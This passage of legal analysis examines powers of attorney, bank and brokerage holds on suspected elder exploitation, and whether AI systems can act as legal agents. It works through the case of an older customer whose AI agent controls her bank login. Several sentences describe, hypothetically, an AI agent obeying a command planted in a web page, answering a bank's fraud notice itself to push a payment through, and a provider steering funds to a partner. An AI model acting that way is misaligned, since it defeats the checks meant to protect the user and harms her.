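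The penalties also vary. In Utah, a court can order the bank to accept the power and to pay the reasonable legal costs of the case. The section doesn't provide for damages, though the Act doesn't rule out other legal claims. Florida also allows damages. *Reliance on document purporting to establish an agency*, in the Illinois Compiled Statutes, makes a person who ignores an agent's direction arbitrarily or without reasonable cause liable for the resulting loss. When Whitton compared state laws in 2008, Alaska had a $1,000 civil penalty and Indiana allowed triple damages. NCCUSL also offered states a narrower version of the section, which penalises refusals only if the principal used the standard statutory form or a military equivalent.

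It isn't clear how well penalties work. In *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act and Financial Institutions*, a memo for banks, Whitton pointed out that eleven states already penalised unreasonable refusals when work on the Act began, and that banks there had not faced liability cases. She inferred that the laws encouraged banks to accept powers promptly. But the lack of cases could also mean that families found it easier to sign another form or seek a guardian than to sue. Illinois was one of the eleven states, and Bart and Neiburger (2026) explain in *Reasonable and Unreasonable Causes for Third Parties To Refuse To Honor* that its legislature had to amend its law because refusals were still frequent, especially by financial institutions. The amendments took effect in January 2025.

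### The six grounds

Under the model Act, a bank may refuse an acknowledged power if any of the following is true:

- It would not have to carry out the same transaction for the principal herself.
- Dealing with the agent or the principal would be inconsistent with federal law.
- It actually knows that the power, or the agent's authority, has ended.
- It asked for a certification, a translation or a legal opinion and met with a refusal.
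- It believes in good faith that the power is invalid or that the agent lacks authority for the act.
- It has told adult protective services, the public office that deals with abuse of vulnerable adults, that the agent or an associate of his may be abusing the principal, or it knows that someone else has.

The rule that a bank may refuse an agent any transaction it needn't carry out for the principal could justify many refusals. If Mrs Ortiz's account has a term like the one that let Barclays refuse Mrs Philipp's third payment, her bank can argue that it may decline a suspicious payment her nephew requests, because it wouldn't have had to make that payment for her.

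A bank's belief that an agent lacks authority only needs to be honest, because the Act defines good faith as "honesty in fact". The bank can refuse on that basis even after the agent has supplied everything it asked for. North Carolina also lets a bank refuse if the agent or the principal has ever broken any agreement with it. Read literally, that would let a bank refuse an agent who once missed a payment on one of its credit cards.

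### When the bank suspects the agent

A bank that fears the agent is exploiting his principal can consider two of these grounds: his lack of authority and the report to adult protective services. Whitton thinks the report may be the only effective way to stop a dishonest agent, because an abusive transaction is usually within the agent's actual authority. She gives the example of a principal who authorises gifts and expects her agent to treat all her grandchildren equally. Once she has lost capacity, he favours his own children, but the power of attorney covers every gift he makes.

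To make a report, the bank need only honestly believe that the principal "may be" a victim of abuse. But according to Whitton's memo, this ground doesn't protect a bank that refuses because it suspects abuse if nobody has made a report.

It is less clear whether the bank could skip the report by claiming that a disloyal agent has no authority. The argument that it could rests on the ordinary agency law rule that an agent has no actual authority to steal from his principal. The model Act leaves common law in place wherever its provisions don't displace it. So a bank employee who honestly believes that the nephew is stealing can correctly conclude from that belief that he lacks authority for the payment.

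The Act's wording counts against this argument. Section 119, which protects people who accept a power, distinguishes an agent who exceeds his authority from one who exercises it improperly. The ground in section 120 mentions only a lack of authority. NCCUSL's comment describes the abuse report as a basis for refusing a valid power when no other ground applies. If every suspicion of theft counted as doubt about authority, requiring a report would have little point.

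Several state legislatures let a bank refuse a power of attorney because of doubts about the agent, without reporting him. In Whitton's account, California and Indiana allow refusal if the bank believes in good faith that the agent is trying to exceed his authority or exercise it improperly. North Carolina lets a bank refuse a power of attorney if there is reasonable cause to question "the appropriateness of its exercise by the agent". Illinois allows refusal if the bank has a reasonable basis for believing that the agent is engaged in fraud or abuse.

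Elsewhere, suspicion of disloyalty alone probably isn't enough. An employee who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the nephew is a thief doesn't believe that he lacks authority. An employee who is convinced that he is a thief has a respectable argument, but the bank would be safer if it also made the report. The bank can also ask a court to review the agent's conduct, but if Mrs Ortiz objects, the court must dismiss the request unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power.

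Under the Act, an agent can't give away the principal's property unless the power expressly allows it. Even then, an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant can't make gifts to himself or to anyone he has a legal duty to support, unless the power allows that too. If a nephew acting as agent tries to give himself $18,000 and the power doesn't allow such gifts, the bank can refuse, whether or not it doubts his honesty.

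### Bank of America's mistake

An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes a Florida case in which a bank acted on a suspicion and had to pay as a result. Clarence Smith Sr. owned an account jointly with a friend from his retirement community. His son, Clarence Jr., who held his power of attorney, noticed withdrawals he found suspicious and asked Bank of America to move $65,000 into a new account in his father's name alone.

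The bank contacted the friend. She objected, accusing the son of stealing his father's money, and the bank refused the transfer. She then withdrew everything and put it in her own account. The father died several weeks later. The son sued, and a jury decided that the bank had not acted reasonably and awarded $64,142 to the father's estate.

An accusation of theft is a serious warning, but this one came from the person who stood to lose access to the money. The requested transfer didn't benefit the son directly, since the new account would have belonged to his father. The father was still alive, and a call to him might have settled the matter.

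It is unclear whether a bank would lose such a case in every state. The jury had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, a test that resembles Florida's older statute, which allowed refusal for "reasonable cause" without defining the phrase. Florida's current section, which dates from 2011, protects a bank that believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority, so an employee who sincerely believed the friend might have had a better defence. In Utah, even if the son had won, he would have needed a claim outside section 120 to recover the lost $64,142.

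The calculation for Mrs Ortiz's payment counted only lost interest as the cost of refusing an honest transfer, which assumes that nobody else can take the money in the meantime. In the Smith case, the refusal left the money exposed, and the principal lost nearly all of it.

### What a bank may overlook

The model Act gives a bank that accepts a power much more protection than English law does. Under section 119, a bank that honestly accepts an acknowledged power, without actual knowledge of a problem, may treat the power as valid and the agent as acting properly. Michigan's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) defines actual knowledge as "knowledge in fact".

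Suppose the nephew sends his fourth payment since spring to the same car dealer. That would put an English bank on inquiry, but the Act would protect a bank whose employee noticed the pattern and honestly didn't conclude that anything was wrong.

The employee could also ask the nephew himself. The Act lets a bank rely on an agent's certification "without further investigation", so his sworn statement is enough unless the bank actually knows it's false. In the Privy Council's Bermudian case, similar assurances didn't protect the buyer.

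Whitton gives practical reasons for the American rule. A large bank may receive hundreds of powers a week in many cities, and it can't easily tell every branch what one of them has heard. Banks' lawyers also told the drafters that privacy rules might stop a trust department from sharing information with the retail side. She also argues that third parties accept powers more readily when the principal carries the risk of invalidity, and that agents can abuse a valid power as easily as an invalid one. This is a good reason not to make banks authenticate every signature, but a weaker reason to protect an employee who can see that the money is going to the agent.

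Most American courts had already reached a similar position without the Act. Whitton cites decisions from Virginia, New York and Minnesota that allowed third parties to rely on clear wording in a power of attorney. An Oregon court disagreed in 2003, holding that a bank should have investigated a transaction in which the agent was dealing with himself. The bank would have a better defence under the Act.

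This protection can fail when a power is forged. Woods Rogers' *When Good Faith Is Not Enough* describes a Virginia lender that accepted one. The lender had no reason to suspect the forgery, its lawyer had reviewed the document, and the agent had certified that the power was valid. The lender still couldn't collect the loan from the couple whose names were on it. The court reasoned that the couple had never acknowledged the power because they hadn't known about it. This is hard to reconcile with the model Act, where a power counts as acknowledged if it is "purportedly" verified before a notary. NCCUSL's comment gives a forged signature as an example of a defect that shouldn't leave a bank unprotected if the bank doesn't know about it. The lender also couldn't foreclose on the couple's property, which is less surprising because the Act doesn't change the ordinary rules about forged transfers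 of land.

### When software reviews the request

Under section 119(f), a business that acts through employees doesn't have actual knowledge of a fact if "the employee conducting the transaction" doesn't know it. Suppose Mrs Ortiz revokes the power at one branch of her bank on Monday, and on Tuesday her nephew takes out $18,000 at another, where the teller hasn't heard. The bank is protected, even though one of its staff knew.

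If the nephew makes the transfer online and software approves it, no employee conducts the transaction. The rule could be read to mean that the bank does not know of a revocation, because no relevant employee knows of it. A bank could then escape liability for ignoring a revocation by removing people from the process. NCCUSL's comment mentions only employees, and the drafters probably did not intend that result in 2006.

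A better reading is that section 119(f) doesn't apply when no employee is involved. A court would then have to ask what the bank itself knew, and Monday's revocation, recorded on its system, would be strong evidence that it knew the authority had ended. This reading also fits Whitton's explanation of the rule, which is that branches may struggle to share information. Software that checks every payment against one central record doesn't have that problem. A bank could still point to privacy rules if the record belonged to a department whose files the software couldn't lawfully use.

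A fraud score differs from a revocation because an alert that gives a payment a 50% chance of being fraudulent isn't knowledge in fact that the nephew is stealing. If the software passes the alert to an analyst who decides whether to pay, the analyst is probably the employee conducting the transaction, so anything the analyst learns would count as knowledge.

The good-faith ground depends on what the bank honestly believes, and a program that automatically rejects the nephew's power of attorney has no beliefs. To rely on that ground, the bank would need an employee who had looked at the case and doubted the nephew's authority. Seven business days should be enough time for that.

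### Naming an AI system or its provider

Under the model Act an agent must be a "person", which includes individuals, corporations, partnerships and "any other legal or commercial entity". An AI system isn't an individual, and it would be a legal entity only if some other law made it one. Several states have barred AI systems from legal personhood. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* listed laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah and a pending bill in Tennessee. By September, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counted Tennessee among the states that had enacted a ban.

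An AI system cannot be an agent under a power of attorney in Utah, because the Utah Code's *Definitions for chapter* (2025) limit agents to persons and under state law an AI system is not a person. If Mrs Ortiz signed a power before a notary there naming her AI agent, she would not have appointed an agent. Her nephew couldn't pass his authority to the software either, because an agent needs express permission to delegate and can delegate only to a person. He could presumably still use an AI agent as a tool, in which case the payments would be his own.

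An AI provider is easier to appoint, because a company is a person under the Act. The Illinois Compiled Statutes also define "person" to include corporations. Since January 2025, a bank in Illinois can't refuse the state's standard short form merely because the form "appoints an entity as the agent". That wording would cover an AI provider, though the legislature may have been thinking of trust companies.

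Florida law would probably bar an AI from serving as agent under a power of attorney. The Florida Statutes' *Qualifications of agent; execution of power of attorney* (2024) requires an agent to be an adult human or a financial institution with trust powers and a place of business in the state. The statutes' *Reimbursement and compensation of agent* allows payment only to spouses, heirs, trust institutions, Florida-licensed lawyers and accountants, and Florida residents who have never acted for more than three principals at once. An ordinary software company with paying subscribers meets neither requirement.

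Some users may have signed something close to a power of attorney without realising it. The model Act's definition covers any record that grants an agent authority to act in the principal's place, whether or not it uses the term, and both the record and the signature can be electronic. A provider's terms of service could meet this definition if they authorise the company itself to act for Mrs Ortiz. Providers have a reason to avoid such wording, because agents under the Act owe duties to their principals. Even if the terms did meet the definition, her bank would not have to accept them, because no notary has acknowledged her signature.

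A notarised power naming the provider would be more useful. A bank in Utah would then have to accept the provider as Mrs Ortiz's agent unless one of the six grounds applied. It probably wouldn't have to let the provider's software log in. If the account terms forbid Mrs Ortiz to use automated tools, the bank needn't let her agent use them either. It could ask the provider to use a separate delegate login or have an employee telephone. It could also ask the provider to certify that Mrs Ortiz was alive and had not revoked the power. A human would have to sign the certification under penalty of perjury, probably without having met her.

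### Mrs Ortiz's nephew, and her software

Suppose Mrs Ortiz lives in Utah and has a notarised power of attorney that gives her nephew general authority over her banking. He first presents it with the order to send $18,000.

If the payee is a roofer, the bank should accept the power and pay. If it has doubts, it can ask the nephew to certify that neither he nor anyone he supports will receive any of the money. Any link between him and the payee is a fact about the agent, so the request seems to be within section 119. If he won't sign, the bank may refuse him. If he signs, the bank has five business days to accept the power, and it keeps its protection even if he lied, as long as it didn't know.

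If the payee is the nephew himself, the bank should ask why. He may be reimbursing himself for money he spent on her behalf, which the Act allows. If he calls the payment a gift, the bank can refuse without making a report, unless the power expressly allows him to make gifts to himself.

The difficult payee is a friend of the nephew's with no obvious trade. The power of attorney probably covers the payment, and the bank has only a suspicion. The bank should ask for the certification and talk to Mrs Ortiz. If it still thinks the nephew may be exploiting her, it should report him to adult protective services and refuse. In North Carolina, it could refuse without reporting him if it had reasonable cause to question what he was doing. If it refused an honest nephew without a valid ground, a Utah court could order it to accept the power of attorney and pay his legal costs. In Florida, it might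 also have to compensate Mrs Ortiz if the refusal lost her a place in a care home.

Nobody has presented an acknowledged power in the case of the AI agent with her password, so sections 119 and 120 of the Act neither require the bank to follow the software's instruction nor protect the bank if it does.

Mrs Ortiz could change this by appointing the provider in a notarised power of attorney that repeated her instruction to pay her bills and put spare cash where it earns more. A Utah bank that accepted the power would have little basis for refusing a transfer to an insured savings account in her name. The bank could still refuse to send the $18,000 to the crypto lender offering 9% if its staff honestly believed her instruction didn't cover that transfer.

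## Laws that let institutions act on suspicion of abuse

Mrs Ortiz's bank can refuse instructions from a nephew whose authority it doubts. But if a swindler persuades her to order the payment herself, the order is valid. Legislatures and regulators have therefore let institutions delay some payments on suspicion alone, usually with some protection if the suspicion is wrong.

### Holds on brokerage accounts

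The most detailed American rule applies to brokerage firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body, writes rules for these firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, last amended in 2022, lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that a protected customer is the target of financial exploitation. The rule protects everyone aged 65 or over, as well as younger adults who seem unable to protect their own interests because of an impairment. Mrs Ortiz, at 79, would qualify even without an impairment.

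The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and the firm must start an internal review immediately. If the review supports its suspicion, the firm can add 10 business days, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state agency or a court. The hold can therefore total 55 business days, or about eleven weeks, though a state agency or court can shorten or lengthen it at any point.

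Within two business days of placing the hold, the firm must give the reason to everyone authorised to use the account and to the customer's trusted contact, a person the customer has named for the firm to call with concerns but who has no power over the account. The firm can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

The rule gives firms a narrow "safe harbor" from three of FINRA's own rules, which deal with honourable conduct, misuse of customers' money and account transfers. It doesn't stop a customer from suing, and it doesn't require a firm to place a hold.

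Congress has now passed a similar measure for mutual funds. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, reports that the Senate approved the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act without objection on 18 November, after a 414–2 vote in the House. The bill was awaiting the president's signature the next day. Funds that opt in could delay paying an investor for 15 business days, and for another 10 if they confirm exploitation. They would have to notify the SEC and ask customers to name a trusted contact.

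In January, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed three more extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum hold from 55 business days to 145, or about six and a half months. It also proposed a new rule, 2166, under which a firm could delay a payment for any adult customer if it reasonably believed that a fraudster was targeting them. The January version allowed a delay of five business days, which FINRA (2026) doubled to ten in the version it filed with the SEC on 13 August, after firms and advocacy groups asked for longer. FINRA's October agenda still listed the filing as pending, and the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide.

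### Reports by banks, and state hold laws

FINRA's rules don't cover banks, and Mrs Ortiz's $60,000 is in a bank account. The federal law that does apply to her bank is the Senior Safe Act of 2018. It protects banks, brokers, insurers and their trained staff from civil and administrative liability for reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to a regulator, the police or adult protective services, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. The Act sets no deadline, doesn't require notice to the customer and doesn't authorize anyone to stop a payment. It is more useful alongside a law that makes a report a ground for refusal, as section 120 of the model power of attorney statute does.

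Banks get their permission to delay payments mostly from state law. Florida's 2024 statute, which resembles FINRA's rule, lets a bank delay a payment for 15 business days, and then for 30 more, if it reasonably believes that someone aged 65 or over, or a vulnerable younger adult, is being exploited. The bank must notify the account's authorised users and trusted contacts in writing within three business days, except for anyone it suspects. Unlike FINRA's rule, the statute makes a bank immune from civil and administrative liability for the delay if it acts in good faith and with reasonable care.

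Washington State gives banks much less time. A refusal there generally lapses after five business days, or ten if the transaction involves a sale of securities, unless a court orders otherwise. The bank must report the matter to adult protective services and the police, and must make a reasonable effort to notify the account's authorised users. The law protects "vulnerable" adults, which for someone living independently generally means being 60 or over and unable to care for themselves. It would probably not cover Mrs Ortiz on the basis of her age alone.

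Tennessee gives a financial institution immunity for refusing a power of attorney because it reasonably suspects the agent of exploiting an elderly or vulnerable principal. An honest nephew who could recover his legal costs in Utah would probably get nothing in Tennessee if the bank's suspicion was reasonable.

### The UK's four business days

An English bank that is on inquiry must hold a payment until it has checked the agent's authority, but payment regulations normally require the money to arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a payment firm wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The firm must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after receipt, and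 it may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, to decide whether to pay.

The customer can be any age. By the end of that first business day, the firm must tell her about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do, unless telling her would be unlawful. The firm gets no general immunity. If the delay makes her liable for charges or interest, for example on a late bill, the firm must cover them.

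These regulations apply only to sterling payments within the UK. Mrs Philipp's transfers to the United Arab Emirates would have fallen outside them.

### Health records

Under the US health-privacy rules, a hospital must ordinarily treat someone with legal authority over a patient's care decisions as if he were the patient, which includes letting him see her records. Section 164.502(g)(5) lets the hospital refuse if it reasonably believes that he has abused or neglected her, or may have done so, or that treating him as her representative could endanger her. The hospital must also decide, using professional judgment, that recognising him is not in her best interest.

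The exception covers patients of any age, has no time limit, and doesn't require the hospital to notify anyone. A hospital that uses it properly doesn't breach the privacy rules but can still face other claims. The exception also doesn't settle whether doctors must follow the representative's treatment decisions, which is mostly a matter of state law.

The hospital could refuse an AI agent's request for Mrs Ortiz's records without relying on this exception. The agent has no legal authority over her care, so the hospital has no duty to treat it as her representative.

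### How often the suspicion is right

Good evidence on this is scarce. The best figures on holds come from a 2020 survey of brokerage firms, which FINRA used to justify its proposals. About 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve at least one matter within 25 business days. For matters that ran longer, 35% of respondents put the average at 26 to 50 business days and 59% put it at 51 to 100. FINRA estimates that about 28% of firms have had a matter that took more than 50 business days.

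These are percentages of firms, so a firm with one slow case in a hundred counts the same as a firm whose cases were all slow. The survey doesn't give the number of holds or the share that ran long. It measures how long firms took, not whether they were right.

PBS News' *Older Americans face financial fraud* (2026) puts the losses that older victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 at nearly $2.4 billion. The agency estimates that the total was $81.5 billion including unreported fraud, according to a FINRA filing cited in InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). If most victims never come forward, a firm that suspects fraud but releases the money may not find out that it was right.

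Firms often don't hear from the investigators either. Some told FINRA that agencies had not finished their investigations when the 55 days ran out, or had not answered requests for an update. The National Adult Protective Services Association, which represents the agencies' staff, said that 55 business days was the average length of an investigation of any kind, and that many financial exploitation cases had stayed open for more than a year.

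It is still possible to work out how accurate a suspicion must be for a hold to be worthwhile. Suppose Mrs Ortiz's $18,000 is on its way to an account paying 5%. A hold costs her about $51 in interest if it lasts 15 business days, $186 if it lasts 55 and $490 if it lasts 145. If the hold would save the whole sum from a thief, it is worth the lost interest once the chance of theft passes roughly 0.3%, 1% and 2.7% respectively. Even a fairly poor detector would meet these thresholds, but the most serious complaints about holds concern losses other than interest.

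### Overriding a competent customer

Under FINRA's rule, a firm's compliance department can freeze the savings of a 79-year-old woman who understands exactly what she is doing. The firm doesn't need any sign that her mind is failing, because her age alone puts her in the protected class. If she is buying a house or paying for a care home, she may lose the house or her place in the home. FINRA concedes that some investors will see holds as an imposition on their autonomy and that holds may disrupt time-sensitive payments. It says it can't estimate the size of these effects.

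Brokers also have a conflict of interest. A broker usually earns money on the assets it keeps, so it has an incentive to delay a customer who is moving to a competitor, and immunity reduces its risk of being held liable for the delay.

Most of FINRA's safeguards aim to prevent careless or self-serving holds. Only staff in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can place or extend one, and the firm must record who decided and why. In its published answers to firms' questions, FINRA allows a firm to restrict the whole account only if it has procedures for letting legitimate payments through. A firm that blocks payments it has no reasonable suspicion about loses the safe harbour for them, so Mrs Ortiz's electricity payment should still go out. The trusted contact can offer a second opinion, though only 42% of investors in a 2024 survey had named one. Of those who hadn't, 81% couldn't recall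 being asked.

The current rule gives the customer no way to end the hold by insisting. She can complain to the firm, or hope that an agency or a court will release the money. The proposed extensions make this harder to defend, because the firm could renew the hold only if the agency had not responded, and an automatic acknowledgement wouldn't count as a response. Her money could stay frozen for another 90 business days because an overworked agency hadn't replied.

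SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, supports the longer maximum, arguing that agencies need the time. It wants firms to have to request extensions every 45 days instead of every 30. The American Securities Association, which also represents brokers, disagrees. Its president told FINRA that innocent investors shouldn't have to endure "months-long freezes". The association suggested alternatives including partial holds and closer monitoring, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*. A partial hold seems better for Mrs Ortiz, since a bank worried about $18,000 doesn't need to freeze the other $42,000.

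The short delay in proposed Rule 2166 is easier to reconcile with a customer's right to make her own mistakes. It is meant to give the firm time to persuade her, away from the fraudster, and she can go ahead once it ends unless an authority steps in. FINRA cites an experiment in which people became more willing to buy falsely advertised goods after researchers stirred up their emotions. It also cites a survey of 1,375 people who had reported scams, in which those who already knew about a type of scam were less likely to lose money to it. Both findings support a pause and a conversation, although neither study tested one. Persuasion has limits, since Mrs Philipp went ahead even after her bank rang.

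### When software orders the payment

The objection about autonomy is much weaker in version B, because Mrs Ortiz may not know that the payment exists, and a delay can't override a judgment she hasn't made. The pause gives the bank time to reach her. It has no calming effect on the AI agent, which wasn't acting out of fear or love. If she replies that she did want the money to go to that payee, the bank has her own instruction and little reason to wait.

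Whether any of these laws permits the pause depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose first that a criminal has hijacked the software. A Florida bank that reasonably suspected this could hold the payment, even if it couldn't identify the criminal, because Mrs Ortiz's age qualifies her for protection. A UK bank could delay a domestic payment whatever her age. If she kept her money with a broker, FINRA's current rule would apply, because it covers any "wrongful or unauthorized taking" of a protected customer's funds.

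FINRA's proposed rule for customers of all ages is slightly harder to apply. It defines fraud as a third party's deceptive scheme that leads to a payment request "based on false or misleading information", and a planted command to send $18,000 may contain no false statement. But FINRA intends the definition to be broad and to include account takeovers, and a criminal who controls the customer's software has done something very similar.

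These laws are harder to apply when an AI agent makes an honest error. The UK regulations require fraud or dishonesty, so they don't apply. The Senior Safe Act defines exploitation as the act of "an individual", so it probably wouldn't protect a report that only a program had blundered. Proposed Rule 2166 applies only if someone has practised deception. Current Rule 2165 is an exception, at least on its wording. The second half of its definition requires an act or omission "by a person", but the first half also covers the unauthorised "use" of a customer's money and mentions no wrongdoer. If the software pays the same electricity bill 40 times in an hour, 39 of those payments are unauthorised uses, and a broker could argue that this is enough. But the rule defines "exploitation", which ordinarily means that somebody is taking advantage, and a regulator might well read the first half in that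 light. A broker that relied on the literal reading would be taking a risk, though not a large one if it rang the customer the same day.

Steering by the provider falls in between. Secretly favouring a partner's savings account may well be dishonest, and a company can count as "a person", but it would be hard to argue that the provider had taken control of her money when the deposit is in her name.

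The payment to the crypto lender offering 9% is the one most likely to be held. If the bank reasonably suspects that the lender is a scam, it can act whether Mrs Ortiz, her nephew or a program gave the order. The fact that software sent the order isn't, by itself, reasonable grounds for suspecting exploitation, and a bank that held every payment on that basis would lose its protection under these laws. If Mrs Ortiz were 40 and in good health, her American bank would have to rely instead on its contract with her or on its ordinary right to check an agent's authority.

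The notice requirement is the other weak point in version B. FINRA counts an email sent within the two days as notice to the customer, but an AI agent that manages Mrs Ortiz's inbox might read that email, treat it as an obstacle to the task and reply that the payment is genuine. A bank or broker that suspects the software should telephone her.

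## Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

A court deciding whether Mrs Ortiz's nephew had authority to move her $18,000 assumes that he is her agent. Her AI agent is software, so the bank has to ask whether the law treats it as her agent or as her tool. If it is her agent, the bank's right to debit her account depends on what she authorised the software to do. If it is her tool, the order is her own, as Mrs Philipp's orders were.

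### Software and the definition of agency

An agency relationship requires the principal's assent, the agent's consent and the principal's control over the agent. Mrs Ortiz assented when she gave the software its standing instruction. But both the principal and the agent must be persons, as Powell points out in a law review article on AI and agency law, and a program isn't a person.

Consent is also missing. As Desai and Riedl observe, people build and launch a program without needing its agreement. The Restatement accepts an agent who outwardly "manifests assent", and a program arguably does this when it answers "I'll take care of it". But that answer puts nobody under a duty unless it counts as the provider's answer, whereas a nephew who gives it to his aunt takes on duties that she can sue him for breaking.

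Control is the requirement that software comes closest to meeting. The principal must be able, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the arrangement. Mrs Ortiz can do all of this, in one respect more easily than with her nephew, because a developer can build software that reports every payment and has little room to depart from instructions. But she can't see or change the provider's instructions to it, and an update may suddenly alter its behaviour.

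A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, although several US states have passed laws against it. Legal personhood would achieve little by itself, because agency law relies on agents wanting to keep their pay, avoid lawsuits and stay out of prison. A program owns nothing and can't go to prison, so someone who won a judgment against it would have nothing to collect.

### Programs as tools

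According to Powell, the Restatement currently treats computer programs as "mere instrumentalities" of the people who use them. On that view, Mrs Ortiz's AI agent has the same legal status as her banking app.

Treating the software as a tool can be worse for her than having an agent. Suppose her nephew buys something against her orders, and the seller knows he is exceeding his instructions. She doesn't have to pay, because he had neither actual nor apparent authority. If the software makes the same purchase, she can't use that argument, because a tool has no authority to exceed. She has to find another way out of the contract, such as the law of mistake.

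In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline argued before a civil tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. The defence would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers.

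### What the statutes on automated contracts settle

American legislatures adopted the tool view long before today's AI agents existed. The main statute is NCCUSL's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without human review. The drafters' example was an online bookshop's ordering system.

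Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Contract law normally requires an intention to make a contract, and the drafters found that intention in the programming and use of the machine. Their comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

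The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested, without explaining how, that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. A court could use this to justify applying section 14 to modern AI agents, or to question whether a program that chooses its own means is still a tool. The first reading seems better, because the definition already covers any program that acts without human review.

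If Mrs Ortiz's software signs her up with the crypto lender offering 9%, the Act prevents either side from arguing that the contract is void merely because no human read it. Ordinary contract law still decides whether she can get out of it for another reason, such as the software misreading her instruction. The Act also leaves other law to decide whether an electronic record counts as hers. It excludes the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code on cheques and funds transfers, because payment systems involve many parties besides the buyer and seller, so it does little to settle whether her bank may debit the $18,000.

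The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts in interstate commerce, including those in New York. Under the Act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition does not settle the hard cases. If a criminal planted the command that the software followed, the parties will dispute whether the action is attributable to Mrs Ortiz.

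Neither the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) nor E-SIGN obliges a bank to deal with a customer's software. UETA, drafted by NCCUSL, applies only between parties that have agreed to do business electronically, and E-SIGN (U.S. Code, 2011) does not require any private person to accept electronic records or signatures. Amazon has gone to court to keep Perplexity's AI shopping agent out of its customers' accounts.

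### The United Nations model law

In July 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, approved a model statute on automated contracting, which countries can enact. Under article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent attribution.

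In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. If Mrs Ortiz's software overlooks a tax bill and locks up her $18,000, these factors all point to her. If it obeys a command that a criminal planted in a web page, the factors conflict, because she deployed the software but the criminal controlled the payment and received the money. A court could reasonably find that the criminal was the user for that payment.

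Under article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action by the system that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a TikTok video in which someone asks an AI assistant to negotiate the purchase of a loaf of bread for $5 and ends up with a $400 loaf. The seller would struggle to enforce that price under the article, which therefore gives the user of a tool something like the protection a principal gets from the limits on apparent authority. It wouldn't help Mrs Ortiz if the software had put her money in a partner's account at 3.3%, because the savings bank would have no reason to think that she expected 5%.

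UNCITRAL considered adding a rule to the model law on how to work out what a person intends or knows when a system acts for them, but left this to judges. The model law also doesn't cover the relationship between the user and the company that supplies the system, and it leaves agency law in place. The model law and the American statutes help to decide whether Mrs Ortiz has a contract with the lender, but they don't require anyone to be loyal to her.

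### The provider as fiduciary, toolmaker or contractor

The provider is a better candidate to owe her duties. It is a legal person, it can agree to act for her, and it usually has money to pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a draft paper submitted anonymously to a machine-learning conference, compares several ways of assigning the roles and reaches the same conclusion. An AI agent can't be the provider's subagent either, because a subagent must answer personally to the principal and put her interests above those of the agent who appointed it.

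Who fills each role depends on whose software it is. A traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight is the third party, because the software works for the airline. Likewise, Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, works for Walmart, not the shopper. Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. That figure doesn't measure Sparky's influence, since people who came to spend more may be more likely to use it. A literary agency that pitches novels through AI, by contrast, would still be its authors' agent.

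Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* summarises three models of the relationship between a provider and its user. The lawyer Diana Stern set out the models, and lawyers, technologists and consumer advocates discussed them at a Stanford Law School workshop in April 2025. The table applies each model to an AI agent that moves Mrs Ortiz's $18,000 to a partner's account, costing her $306 a year in interest.

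| Model | What the provider owes | The partner's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiduciary | Loyalty to the user within the scope of the task | A breach, unless she knew of the deal and agreed to it |
| Technology provider | A tool, which the user employs at her own risk | Probably no breach, unless the provider misled her |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract specifies | A breach only if the contract promised something like the best insured rate |

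A company might choose the first model voluntarily, since Consumer Reports expects loyalty to become a selling point. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood 2026), written for a Stanford project on loyal AI agents, proposes something closer to the third, in which loyalty is a contractual promise and outsiders can observe whether the company keeps it. Mrs Ortiz wouldn't first have to prove that the law considers the company her fiduciary, but she would still depend on the company to offer the promise.

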